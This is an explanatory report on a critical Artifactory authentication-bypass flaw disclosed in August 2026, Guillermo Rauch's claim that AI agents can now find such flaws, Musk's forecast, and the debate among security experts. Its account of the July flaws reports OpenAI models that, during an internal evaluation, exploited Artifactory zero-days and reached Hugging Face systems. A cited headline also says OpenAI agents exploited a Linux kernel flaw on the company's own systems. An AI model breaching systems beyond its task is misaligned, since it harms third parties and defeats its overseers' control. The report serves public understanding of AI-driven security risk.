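# Guillermo Rauch's August 2026 post on the JFrog Artifactory flaw and AI agents

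## The Artifactory flaw that JFrog disclosed in August 2026

On 28 August 2026 the software company JFrog disclosed a critical security flaw in Artifactory, a server that many companies use to store the software they build. The flaw could let anyone who reached the server over a network take control of it without logging in. Two days later Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the web hosting company Vercel, wrote on X that the flaw suggested AI agents can now find such vulnerabilities. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a terminal. In the exchange that followed, Elon Musk forecast that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

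Rauch's inference starts from one flaw in Artifactory. JFrog published a fair amount of detail about how severe the flaw is and which servers have it, but gave no details about who or what found it.

### What Artifactory does

Much of a modern program comes from packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that a build tool downloads by name and version number. A company with hundreds of programmers usually doesn't want every machine fetching packages directly from the public internet, so it puts a server such as Artifactory in between. Artifactory keeps copies of outside packages, stores the packages that the company's own teams write, and offers both through one address. It also stores finished work, including container images (a program together with everything it needs to run) and the builds that the company will install or ship.

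JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, the release notes for customers who run the server themselves, describes support for JavaScript, Python and .NET packages, Docker images, Linux packages and AI models in the format of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The release of 27 July 2026 added plugins for AI coding tools such as Claude and Cursor. AVID, a database of vulnerabilities in AI systems, includes an older Artifactory flaw because developers of AI systems use Artifactory to store their models and the code those models depend on.

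This makes Artifactory part of the software supply chain, meaning the packages, tools and servers through which software passes before it reaches its users. An administrator of the server decides who may read from it and write to it, and can add, replace or delete what it holds. A build tool normally installs whatever package the server returns. So someone who gains an administrator's powers could alter one widely used package and have the change end up in every program the company later builds with it, although a team that checks its packages against signatures or fingerprints kept elsewhere might notice the swap. In *CVE-2026-82329*, the security vendor GajShield warns of harm to both the server and the software that an organisation later distributes.

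JFrog offers Artifactory as a cloud service and as a self-hosted edition that customers run on their own machines. The cloud service generally gets a new minor version every week, and the self-hosted edition gets one about once a quarter. JFrog can fix the cloud service itself, but self-hosted customers have to install each fix themselves.

### What JFrog published on 28 August

Security researchers and software makers track vulnerabilities by CVE number, a public identifier for a single flaw. JFrog is authorized to assign these numbers to flaws in its own products. According to MITRE's official record, *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026), JFrog reserved CVE-2026-82329 at 14:26 UTC on 28 August and published the entry four hours later.

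The title of that record includes the term "authentication bypass", which means a flaw that lets someone use a system without proving who they are. In a one-sentence description, JFrog warned that a weakness in Artifactory's authentication "may allow an unauthenticated attacker with network access to obtain administrative privileges", and that this applied to the default configuration. The attacker needs only a connection to the server, with no account or password, and the owner need not have changed a setting or made a mistake. The attacker could gain the most powerful role on the server, whereas many flaws expose only some restricted files.

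Other authentication bypasses in Artifactory have been much milder. JFrog gave a Medium rating to CVE-2022-0668 and to a bypass it had disclosed on 12 August, which worked only "under specific cache conditions". The flaw Rauch wrote about differed in that it required no special conditions. JFrog classified it as "improper authentication", a public category for failures to check properly that users are who they claim to be.

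JFrog listed 43 Artifactory flaws between 27 July and 28 August. The flaw in this advisory, which came at the end of that period, was the only one that JFrog rated Critical and the first to get that rating since August 2024. In the nearly two years before the increase began, JFrog had listed only one new flaw of any severity. Part of the increase came from a set of vulnerabilities that OpenAI's models found and JFrog patched on 27 July (the July flaws). Forkast reported that JFrog's chief technology officer, Yoav Landman, said the August flaw is unrelated to the chain of flaws that OpenAI's models had used. JFrog did not credit anyone in the advisory with finding the August flaw, so people who read it on the day it appeared had no direct evidence of whether AI played a part in the discovery.

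A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. The Artifactory flaw was no longer a zero-day when the public heard of it, because JFrog released the fixes with the announcement. JFrog must have known of the flaw for at least a little while before that, because it had already protected its cloud service.

### Affected and fixed versions

Cloud customers did not need to take any action. JFrog recommended that self-hosted customers upgrade, and offered a temporary workaround to those who could not upgrade quickly. It maintains several branches of Artifactory so that customers can get security fixes without moving to a branch with new features. It issued a fix for each of six branches.

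| Branch | Affected versions in JFrog's advisory | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| 7.111 | 7.111.4 up to the fix | 7.111.21 |
| 7.117 | 7.117.0 to 7.117.27 | 7.117.28 |
| 7.125 | 7.125.0 to 7.125.19 | 7.125.20 |
| 7.133 | 7.133.0 to 7.133.28 | 7.133.29 |
| 7.146 | 7.146.0 to 7.146.36 | 7.146.38 |
| 7.161 | 7.161.0 to 7.161.19 | 7.161.20 |

There are gaps between the branch numbers because JFrog does not make every release available to self-hosted customers, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software support periods. JFrog's advisory gives 7.111.21 as both the end of the affected range and the fix, and it omits 7.146.37 from both the affected and fixed versions. The CVE record clarifies that every version in the 7.111 branch before 7.111.21 is affected, as is 7.146.37.

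A bigger gap in JFrog's advisory is that it lists branches older than 7.111 among neither the affected nor the fixed versions, so a hurried reader might conclude that they are safe. The CVE record, whose contents JFrog also supplied, lists them as affected. Its first affected range runs from version 0 up to 7.111.21, which includes every older release. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) uses the same cutoff, "prior to 7.111.21".

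JFrog's support policy probably explains the mismatch. According to JFrog's *Artifactory End of Life*, the company supports a self-hosted branch for 18 months from its first release. Support for branch 7.98 ended in April 2026, and support for 7.104 ended on 30 July, about four weeks before the disclosure. At disclosure, the oldest supported branch was 7.111, with eight weeks left. Its first self-hosted release was 7.111.4, which is where the advisory's affected range begins. The range therefore seems to start at the oldest release JFrog still supported, not at the release that introduced the flaw. If so, a customer still on 7.104 had an exposed server with no patch for that branch, and needed to move to a newer one.

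Even on the newest branch, 7.161, JFrog published five self-hosted releases between 27 July and 28 August, four of them with security fixes. Version 7.161.19, released on 25 August, still had the August flaw, so administrators who installed it had to upgrade again three days later.

### How the flaw scored 9.8

JFrog gave the flaw a score of 9.8 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way of rating severity from 0 to 10 that the non-profit FIRST maintains. Scores of 9.0 and above count as Critical. The scorer chooses from a few values for each of eight properties of the flaw, and a formula calculates the score from those choices. JFrog published its choices, and FIRST publishes the number assigned to each, so anyone can recalculate the score.

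| Property | JFrog's choice | Number in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on a network | 0.85 |
| Complexity of the attack | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges needed beforehand | None | 0.85 |
| Action needed from another user | None | 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of availability | High | 0.56 |
| Scope | Unchanged | (selects the formula) |

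The first four numbers measure how easy the flaw is to exploit. The formula multiplies them together and scales the result:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The next three measure the damage. Confidentiality is about who can read the data, integrity about whether anyone can tamper with it, and availability about whether the server keeps working. The formula combines the three so that each further loss adds less than the one before:

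Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)] = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.873

The sum is 9.760. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, which gives 9.8. (The vulnerability tracker Intruder shows the two parts as 3.9 and 5.9 in Intruder's *CVE-2026-82329* (2026), but the formula adds them before rounding.)

The severity depends on both the access an attacker needs and the damage the flaw allows. If the attacker had needed an ordinary user account first, the third number would have dropped from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score to 8.8, which is High rather than Critical. If the flaw had still required no account but had exposed data without allowing tampering or disruption, it would have scored 7.5.

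"Scope unchanged", in the last row of the table, means that the score covers only harm to the vulnerable system itself and whatever falls under the same access controls. The score therefore leaves out altered packages that end up in other programs, the harm that makes Artifactory such an attractive target. Every other property is at its worst value, so 9.8 is the highest score possible for a flaw of unchanged scope. If JFrog had counted effects on other systems, the formula would have given 10.0.

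The default configuration, by contrast, doesn't affect the score. FIRST tells scorers to assume that the software is configured however the attack requires, so a flaw that worked only with a rare setting could also reach 9.8. But configuration matters a lot to customers. The July flaws, for instance, added up to a critical attack only where the owner had switched on anonymous access, which Artifactory leaves off by default. FIRST's rules also call for the value "network" even when the attacker must already be inside a company's internal network, so the score doesn't imply that a given server was reachable from the internet.

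More generally, the score measures how bad an attack would be, not how likely one is. The US government's National Vulnerability Database states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." FIRST defines optional adjustments for factors such as the availability of attack code, but the 9.8 doesn't include them. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. For the August flaw, that estimate was 14.3% on 26 November 2026, higher than for 97% of all CVE entries, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-82329*. By then, attackers had already used the flaw, starting within days of its disclosure.

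The flaw's score of 9.8 is closer to a place in a severity ranking than a measurement of damage. FIRST describes how a committee of specialists sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups, after which the formula was tuned until its output roughly matched their sorting, with a tolerance of half a point. About 15% of CVE entries rate as Critical, according to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, Risk Based Prioritization's guide for security teams. FIRST excludes the number of customers and the financial cost of a breach from the scoring system, so the August flaw would have scored 9.8 even if only one company had run Artifactory.

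## Rauch's post and his exchange with Musk

Guillermo Rauch opened his post of 30 August with the 9.8 score. A programmer by background, he founded Vercel in 2015. The company hosts websites and web applications from code that developers upload. It also maintains Next.js, a widely used free toolkit for building websites, and sells tools for building software with AI. Rauch therefore has a commercial interest in AI agents. He had also recently experienced a serious security breach.

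### The April breach at Vercel

In April 2026 an attacker got into some of Vercel's internal systems. In its security bulletin, Vercel (2026) traced the breach to Context.ai, a third-party AI tool that a Vercel employee used. The attacker used a compromise of Context.ai to take over the employee's Google work account and then reach Vercel's systems. There the attacker read some customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program loads when it runs and often include passwords and access keys. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials.

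Vercel also publishes packages that other companies build into their software, so the breach could have spread much further. After checking with GitHub, Microsoft and others, Vercel reported that nobody had tampered with those packages.

Rauch wrote on X that the attackers who breached Vercel were "significantly accelerated by AI", according to PiunikaWeb's *Vercel CEO blames AI for accelerating internal data breach* (2026). Vercel's bulletin does not include that claim. The company called the attacker "highly sophisticated", citing the speed of the operation and the attacker's detailed knowledge of Vercel's product. An attacker with AI help would probably move fast, but a well-prepared human team can too, and Vercel published nothing that would distinguish the two. The only AI mentioned in the bulletin is Context.ai, the product through which the attacker got in, which has no bearing on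 whether the attacker used AI. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

The August post was at least the second time in about four months that Rauch had linked a security event to AI. In April he could draw on his own company's logs and investigators, but this time he was writing about JFrog's product, and JFrog had not disclosed who found the flaw or how.

### The thread in order

Rauch published his first post at 17:56 UTC on 30 August, a time calculated from the post's ID number. Intruder, which collects social media posts about vulnerabilities, has a copy of the opening. Rauch began with the disclosure two days earlier and the score of 9.8, which he called "disastrous" and compared to an earthquake of the same magnitude. He said the flaw was so serious because it affected default configurations and required no login or user action. The copy ends mid-sentence, and possibly mid-word,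 at "It's an RCE b". It is about 270 characters long, close to X's standard limit of 280, so Intruder probably stored only the start of a longer post.

The copy ends before Rauch gets to AI agents, so it lacks his wording on that point and any reasons he gave. The wording matters because "an agent probably found this flaw" and "agents can now find flaws like this one" are different claims. JFrog could confirm or refute the first by naming the finder, but the second could be true even if a person found the August flaw without any AI.

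By 31 August the post had 344,718 impressions, 2,488 likes, 185 reposts, 61 quote posts, 113 replies and 965 bookmarks. An impression is one display of the post, so fewer people probably saw it. Intruder rated the social media attention to the flaw at 62 out of 100, relative to other trending vulnerabilities of the past year. Rauch's was the only post that Intruder listed for the flaw, and there are no matching counts for the replies. Some of the impressions may have come from Musk's followers, since he had joined the thread by the early hours of 31 August, UTC.

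Musk reportedly first replied by recalling a remark by Google co-founder Larry Page about AI's aptitude for hacking. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, paraphrased Musk's reply without quoting him or Page. It is unclear when Page made the remark, or whether he was describing existing AI systems or predicting what later ones would do.

Rauch replied that "but it can't do this one other thing" was almost used up in 2026. When an AI model masters a task, sceptics often play down the progress by pointing to another task it still can't do. Rauch meant that they were running out of such tasks.

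Musk then forecast that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He posted this at 1:54 UTC on 31 August, about eight hours after Rauch's first post. In the United States it was still the evening of 30 August (9:54 pm in New York and 6:54 pm in California).

The subject broadened over those eight hours. Rauch began with one flaw in one product, Musk's remark about Page was about hacking in general, Rauch's reply was about the remaining limits of AI, and Musk's forecast covered all digital work. None of the known replies adds evidence about how anyone found the Artifactory flaw. Someone could reject Rauch's reading of that flaw and still accept Musk's forecast, or the reverse.

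### How the post compares with JFrog's account

Most of what Rauch wrote about the flaw itself was accurate. The table compares the opening of his post with JFrog's advisory and MITRE's CVE record.

| Rauch's description | JFrog's account |
|---|---|
| Disclosed "two days ago" | Record published at 18:27 UTC on 28 August, about 47 and a half hours before the post |
| Critical authentication bypass | "Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access", rated Critical |
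| CVSS score of 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Affects default configurations | The same |
| No authentication needed | The same |
| No user interaction needed | The same, in the breakdown of the score |
| "RCE" | No mention; JFrog wrote of administrative privileges |

Rauch was more definite than JFrog, which wrote "potential" in the title of its advisory and "may allow" in its description of the flaw. This turned out to matter little, because attackers were using the flaw within days. The earthquake comparison and the term "RCE" are more of a problem.

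Rauch wrote that the score was "like a 9.8 earthquake on the seismic scale". Earthquake magnitudes are logarithmic, and each whole step up means about 32 times the energy. The strongest earthquake on record, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5. A 9.8 earthquake would release nearly three times as much energy.

A CVSS score of 9.8 is far less exceptional than a magnitude 9.8 earthquake, given how many CVE entries are rated Critical. One point of earthquake magnitude represents about a 32-fold difference in energy, but CVSS points don't work that way. If an attacker had needed a user account first, the score would have dropped to 8.8. That would have been a real obstacle, but it would not have made the flaw 32 times smaller. Magnitude also measures an earthquake that has already happened, whereas a CVSS score describes the harm an attack could do. Rauch was right that 9.8 is close to the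 top of the scale, but the comparison makes the flaw look like a once-in-a-century event. A reader who took it that way would probably also overestimate what finding the flaw shows about AI.

### What Rauch may have meant by "RCE"

RCE stands for remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run code of their choosing on someone else's machine. JFrog did not describe the August flaw as RCE.

The missing text might have cleared this up. If Rauch wrote "RCE bug", he was calling the flaw itself an RCE, which goes beyond what JFrog had published. If he wrote "RCE because" or "RCE by", he was probably about to explain how someone with administrator access could run code.

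Such an explanation would have been reasonable, since an Artifactory administrator can alter packages that other machines install. *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* (Bissett, 2026) and *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches* (Smith, 2026) both stressed this danger to the software supply chain. But security researchers usually reserve "RCE" for code that runs on the vulnerable machine. In the supply-chain case, the code runs on another machine, and only after someone has fetched the altered package.

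The label makes no difference to the severity score, because a flaw that let an attacker run code on the server without logging in would typically also get 9.8, with the same values for access and damage. The label matters more to the argument about AI, because finding a gap in a login check is a separate achievement from building an attack that runs code on a server, which may take several more steps. JFrog's text supports only the claim that someone found a gap in a login check.

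### Errors in accounts of the exchange

Musk named no professions in his post, but the Free Press Journal reported that he had listed coding, research, writing, analysis, design, legal work, accounting, customer support and scientific modelling. The newspaper took the list from a summary of the exchange circulating on X. The list doesn't widen Musk's forecast, since "anything digital" already covers every item, but it gives the impression that he had considered fields such as accounting and legal work individually and reached a view on each.

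The newspaper also weakened the forecast, saying in its opening sentence that AI would match or exceed human ability in "nearly every category of digital work". Musk had predicted a superhuman level at anything digital, so AI that only matched humans would not meet his forecast. The newspaper put the deadline at "roughly the next year", although the end of 2027 was 16 months away. It did make clear that the forecast excludes physical work, which it called "shaping atoms".

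A more serious mix-up occurs in the AI incident database of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns*, a summary labelled "AI generated", puts a warning from Musk about AI's hacking abilities next to OpenAI's discovery of nine zero-days in Artifactory. Those were the July flaws, but Rauch's post was about the August flaw, which JFrog called unrelated. Anyone who relied on the summary would think that Musk was reacting to a flaw that AI was known to have found, when it was in doubt whether AI had found the August flaw.

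The OECD entry also classes the matter as a possible future danger, on the grounds that no harm or incident had yet occurred. This appears to conflict with JFrog's account of the July flaws. In a 5 August update, JFrog (2026) discussed its work with OpenAI on those flaws alongside "the Hugging Face incident", which OpenAI's team had just publicly reconstructed at the Black Hat security conference.

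## Three views of what such flaws say about AI

Security specialists had been arguing about AI and vulnerabilities for months before Rauch wrote about Artifactory. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws for general release. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who has written about security for decades, and George Hotz, the first hacker to unlock an iPhone, both responded that spring. They were writing about Mythos, but their arguments also apply to the Artifactory flaw, and neither man would draw quite the same conclusion as Rauch.

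### Rauch: agents now do the work of rare experts

Artifactory is a mature product. After a long quiet period, the August flaw came only a month after JFrog patched the flaws that OpenAI's models had found. Flaws should rarely surface this close together if only a handful of experts can find them. Rauch took this as a sign that agents can now find them too.

Thomas Ptacek makes a fuller version of this argument in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, starts by asking why so much software has escaped attack. He attributes this partly to good defences and partly to "a scarcity of elite attention". Attacking one kind of program well takes long study of obscure details, and the best researchers spend that effort on valuable, prestigious targets such as web browsers, and far less of it on printers, routers and databases.

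Ptacek thinks agents end the scarcity. Models are trained on vast amounts of source code and on published descriptions of the ways software fails. Much of the search for flaws consists of matching code against those known failures and checking whether an attacker could reach the weak spot. Because an attack either works or doesn't, an agent can check whether it has succeeded, and it can keep trying for as long as it runs. Ptacek therefore expected attackers to stop choosing their targets carefully and aim at everything.

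An internal storage server is the sort of unglamorous target he had in mind. One detail fits less well. Ptacek remarks that vulnerabilities tend not to hide in the obvious security code, whereas the August flaw was a failure to check who a user is. (JFrog's label describes the result, so the faulty code could still be somewhere less obvious.)

The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. News of the July flaws would have drawn human researchers to Artifactory as well, and JFrog had good reason to search its own code. A second severe flaw within weeks is roughly what one would expect after that much publicity, even if no agent was involved.

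Ptacek described his forecast to veteran researchers, and none disputed its direction. One thought layered defences would still make working attacks hard to build, even after flaws became easy to find. Another expected agents to do well at variations on documented techniques, but pointed out that many techniques have never been written down. Ptacek accepts that this leaves room for people at the very top of the field. He adds that most of the work isn't new science, and that the most damaging flaws he found himself tended to be boring.

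Rauch benefits if people believe that agents match experts. In *Vercel CEO Guillermo Rauch*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he predicted that AI would create applications on demand for individual users, and said that ChatGPT had become one of Vercel's fastest-growing sources of customers. But a warning that agents can break into developers' servers is an unlikely way to promote Vercel, which had suffered a breach four months earlier.

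### Schneier: many models can do it, so access and speed matter

Schneier accepts that today's models are very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but he doubts that Anthropic's Mythos was special. In his May 2026 essay *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, he pointed to a British government assessment that put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a par with Mythos. He also cited the security company Aisle, which had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

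Anthropic had given Mythos to only about 50 organisations, according to Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic said defenders needed time to secure the most important systems before comparable models became widely available. But if Schneier is right, comparable models were already available. He suggested that Anthropic had less noble motives, since Mythos was very expensive to run and hints of a dangerous ability could raise the company's valuation.

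A security researcher who writes as xm4ch1n3 (2026) agrees with Aisle that a much weaker open model finds the same flaws, "provided you point it at the right target". Knowing where to look is a large part of the job, so a model that has to be shown the right place is not yet equal to one that searches a whole program unaided.

Later events support Schneier on this point, with a similar caveat. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 several teams using AI models found the same critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. One team found it with a very simple request to a model, but only after hearing that a serious PHP problem was coming.

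If many models share the ability, the outcome depends on who uses it and how quickly fixes follow. Defenders can search the same code as attackers and remove flaws for good, but a fix protects only the people who install it. Schneier notes that some systems can't be patched and many others never are, and he suspects that finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing one. He expects the short term to be more dangerous, but he expects defenders to have the advantage in the long term because AI will also get better at writing secure software.

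A few months earlier, Schneier (2025) had sounded gloomier, warning in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI could tip the balance completely towards attackers and that people could no longer count on having time to patch. The two essays are consistent if the danger comes first and the improvement later. But neither essay gives a length for the dangerous period, and the improvement depends on companies using AI to repair their old code as well as to write new code.

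On this view, it matters little to Artifactory's users whether a person or an agent found the August flaw, but it mattered how soon each self-hosted customer acted on JFrog's advisory.

Schneier writes books and gives talks about security, so public worry about the subject probably helps him, but he has no AI model to sell.

### Hotz: flaws are plentiful and few people look

Hotz answered Anthropic in a LinkedIn post. According to telecomlive's *Why Anthropic and everyone else ‘scared’ of the company’s latest AI model*, he said he could find zero-days faster and more cheaply than Mythos if not for the restrictions on bug bounties, the payments companies offer for reports of flaws in their products. He offered to produce one zero-day a day until the next major model came out, and wrote of such flaws, "These things are not that hard to find in most software."

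Hotz's argument is about incentives. A skilled person who attacks other people's software without permission risks a lawsuit or prosecution, and bounty programmes pay only for work done on the company's terms. Criminals don't care about permission, but in Hotz's view, as xm4ch1n3 summarises it, they usually aren't skilled. Very few skilled people are therefore both free to look for flaws and paid to do it, so the flaws accumulate. On this view, an AI company that finds thousands of them has mainly shown that it was willing to pay for a search.

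Sony sued Hotz over his work on the PlayStation 3 and settled on condition that he stop hacking its products, according to the *George Hotz* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Google later hired him for Project Zero, its team that looks for zero-days.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, which sells security products, is unimpressed for a related reason. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," he told Fortune (2026). He said many known ones already go unfixed, so finding more of them faster doesn't change much. His point shifts attention from Anthropic's model to the kind of work his own industry does.

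Artifactory's history gives Hotz some support. The August flaw needed no special conditions, yet it remained in the default configuration of a widely used product until 2026. Lack of pay seems a likelier main reason than lack of permission, because researchers can install and examine the self-hosted edition, which they can't do with a bank's internal systems.

Hotz could also point to the amount of computing used in the events that involved the July flaws. JFrog estimated that the full chain of events behind the Hugging Face incident took 3 million GPU hours, which is about 340 GPUs (the processors that run most AI models) working for a year. A team of good hackers with a comparable budget might have found the same flaws. But the figure covers the whole incident, including work unrelated to finding flaws in Artifactory, so it can't be used to calculate how much computing it took to find each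 flaw.

xm4ch1n3 called Hotz's post "the dumbest take I've read lately", suspected him of trolling, and noted that he had closed his LinkedIn account. The serious objection is that Hotz was answering a claim nobody had made. Software can be full of bugs and AI can still make attackers much more effective. xm4ch1n3 adds that criminals include highly skilled groups as well as amateurs, and that bounty programmes already let people hack legally. The last point has become shakier. Risky Bulletin reports that floods of AI-written submissions have led several programmes to close or to ban such reports.

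Treating effort and ability as alternatives has a further problem. Experts were scarce, and a company could buy only as much of their effort as there were people to hire. If an agent lets a company buy competent searching without hiring them, that is a new ability, even if Hotz could have found each flaw in an afternoon.

Hotz has a business interest too. He founded tiny corp, which develops the tinybox, a machine Ivers calls a "personal AI server" in *'Commoditizing the Petaflop' with George Hotz of the tiny corp*. A machine for running AI at home is worth less if the best models are too dangerous to release, so he probably gains when people stop believing they are. He also has a reputation as a hacker to maintain, and offering a zero-day a day may help.

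### Where the views meet and where they part

The three views are compatible in many respects. Ptacek starts from nearly the same premise as Hotz, that software few experts examine contains undiscovered flaws, but reaches Rauch's conclusion. Schneier could agree with both and add that the result depends on who searches first and who installs the fix. The three views differ on four questions.

Whether AI found the August flaw matters mainly to Rauch's argument, since the other two don't depend on it. The question may not have a yes-or-no answer. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that even before the Mythos announcement, many top vulnerability hunters were complaining that their job had become mostly running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. So whoever found the August flaw may well have used AI for some of the work. That makes Rauch's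 guess more likely to be right but less informative about AI, because a person may have chosen the target and judged the results.

The dispute over how well agents find flaws elsewhere is partly about what to compare them with. Hotz compares them with a skilled human who has the time and permission to look. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) compares them with older AI, arguing that even if last year's models could have found the same flaws, models from five years ago could not. An agent could easily outperform those older models and still fall short of a skilled human. The most useful evidence would come from code that experts had already searched hard, because neglect couldn't explain why a flaw there had been missed. Anthropic offered such an example, a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, but Hotz was not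 impressed.

Whether attackers or defenders gain depends heavily on speed. Willison (2026) relayed an account from the Cambridge computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who saw probes of a website about ten minutes after developers shared a security fix for discussion. He would normally have expected them to take a few days. Artifactory's defenders moved much more slowly than those attackers. Smith reported that in September attackers were using three of its flaws weeks after patches came out. Hotz's premise is awkward for his own argument, because if a lack of skill holds most criminals back, they have the most to gain from a tool that supplies it.

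The broadest disagreement is about whether skill at hacking predicts skill at other digital work, as Musk's forecast implies. According to iProUP's *Elon Musk advirtió que la IA hackeará mejor que cualquier experto humano* (2026), Musk placed cybersecurity first among the digital fields where machines will overtake experts. Ptacek argues that hacking suits agents so well because success is easy to test. A legal brief or a business plan can't be checked so quickly. If Ptacek is right, agents could improve much faster at hacking than at most office work.

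Schneier expects the skill to carry over to at least some other fields. He thinks tax law, with its rules, inputs and outputs, is enough like computer code that the same models should find many new loopholes in it. He says the same of environmental and food safety rules. He still expects lawyers and accountants to sort the loopholes that work from the ones that don't. In hacking, an agent can do much of that checking itself.

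## What AI agents had found in Artifactory

JFrog has not said publicly who found the August flaw or whether the finder used AI. But AI had found other serious flaws in Artifactory before Rauch wrote his post, and for some of them there is good evidence that AI found them.

### Who found the August flaw

JFrog could have named a finder in its advisory, its release notes or the CVE record, but none of them credits anyone. The advisory still named nobody in late November 2026. The release notes for version 7.161.20, the first fixed version on what was then the newest branch, give the flaw one line. MITRE's CVE record of the August flaw omits the optional field for credits. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added to the record in early September, but its addition reports only that attackers were using the flaw.

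People were finding severe flaws in Artifactory before AI agents were much use for such work. JFrog used to thank finders in its advisories, and did so in seven of the eight it published in 2024. In three of those it thanked Matthias Kaiser, a researcher at Apple. One of the flaws he found, rated Critical, let a user with few privileges become an administrator.

None of the advisories from July and August 2026 credits anyone, so the lack of a credit in this one means little. The CVE record doesn't name a finder either, which means a bit more because the records of the July flaws do. JFrog's own staff may have found the flaw while searching their code after the July patch, and companies often leave their employees out of the credits. An outside finder may have asked to stay anonymous. Or JFrog may have skipped the field in a hurry, since it reserved the CVE number only four hours before publication.

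AI could have played a part in any of these cases. In July JFrog wrote that its teams "collaborate continuously" with OpenAI's to find and patch vulnerabilities, so even a discovery inside JFrog might have involved OpenAI's models. JFrog's technology chief, Yoav Landman, said the August flaw is unrelated to the chain used by OpenAI's models, but someone could still have found it with AI in another way.

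A credit could still exist out of public view, because since mid-September JFrog's public release notes have contained much less detail, and customers have to log in to read the full version.

The missing credit is about as likely if an agent found the flaw as if a person did, so it does little to support or weaken Rauch's inference. Evidence that agents can find flaws like this one has to come from other cases, and the best of them was a month old when he wrote the post.

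### The July flaws

OpenAI's models used flaws in Artifactory and reached Hugging Face systems during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI's security team reported the flaws to JFrog, which released fixes on 27 July. JFrog wrote in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that the models had autonomously identified "previously unknown zero-day vulnerabilities" in self-hosted installations.

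Software makers rarely say so plainly that AI found flaws in their product. JFrog had something to gain from saying so, because a flaw is less embarrassing if finding it took an extraordinary new technology. But OpenAI and Hugging Face had jointly disclosed the incident the week before, even though it made neither company look good.

#### Eight flaws or nine

Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* lists nine July flaws, while Willison (2026) counted eight. According to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026), eight of the nine CVE records credit researchers at OpenAI, and the ninth, for CVE-2026-65922, credits Uri Katz of the security company Oligo Security. The count of nine includes Katz's flaw because JFrog fixed it in the same update as the eight that OpenAI reported.

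JFrog's advisory page lists 13 Artifactory flaws under 27 July: the nine fixed in the July update and four that JFrog had fixed in earlier releases. One of those four, CVE-2026-65618, is also credited to OpenAI researchers, according to *Before the Hugging Face Breach*. That fits JFrog's remark that it had worked with OpenAI's security teams before. OpenAI researchers therefore reported at least nine flaws in total, though not the same nine that the July update fixed.

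#### Models or researchers

The CVE records name only people, and four names recur: Kostya Kortchinsky, Matthew Bryant, Khai Tran and Amy Burnett. But JFrog credited OpenAI's models. Both can be right if the models found the flaws and the researchers then interpreted, confirmed and wrote up the findings.

Some of the eight flaws may also have had no part in the incident. *Before the Hugging Face Breach* notes that OpenAI had mentioned a single zero-day while JFrog mentioned several, and that neither company had confirmed that the published flaws were the ones the models used. Researchers who examined Artifactory after the incident could easily have found more, with or without AI. So there is good evidence that OpenAI's models found zero-days in Artifactory, but not that they found exactly eight on their own.

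By late August, at least one flaw had been more firmly linked to the models. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*, reported that CISA had added "a JFrog vulnerability exploited by OpenAI agents" to its KEV catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities known to be used in attacks. The article appeared at 12:36 UTC on 28 August, almost six hours before JFrog disclosed the August flaw, so it must have been about a different one. But anyone who saw both pieces of news that day could easily have concluded that OpenAI's agents had found the flaw Rauch then wrote about.

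#### How severe the July flaws were

JFrog rated four of the eight flaws High and four Medium. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists a score of 8.8 for CVE-2026-66014, near the top of the High range (*CVE-2026-66014*, 2026), and 6.5 for CVE-2026-65925 (*CVE-2026-65925*, 2026).

Of the eight, CVE-2026-66014 is the closest to the August flaw. JFrog categorized both as improper authentication and gave them similar titles, "Potential Authentication Bypass Leading to Privilege Escalation" in July and "Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access" in August. Unlike the August flaw, the July one works only "under specific conditions". Still, OpenAI had already reported a flaw of the same general kind in the same product, which supports Rauch's broader claim better than anything known about the August flaw itself.

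The scores also understate what the models did, because a CVSS score rates one flaw by itself, and an attacker can chain several, using each to gain the access needed for the next. JFrog said the July flaws could be combined into a critical attack, but only where the owner had turned on anonymous access, which lets people use Artifactory without an account. JFrog advises against that setting on production servers.

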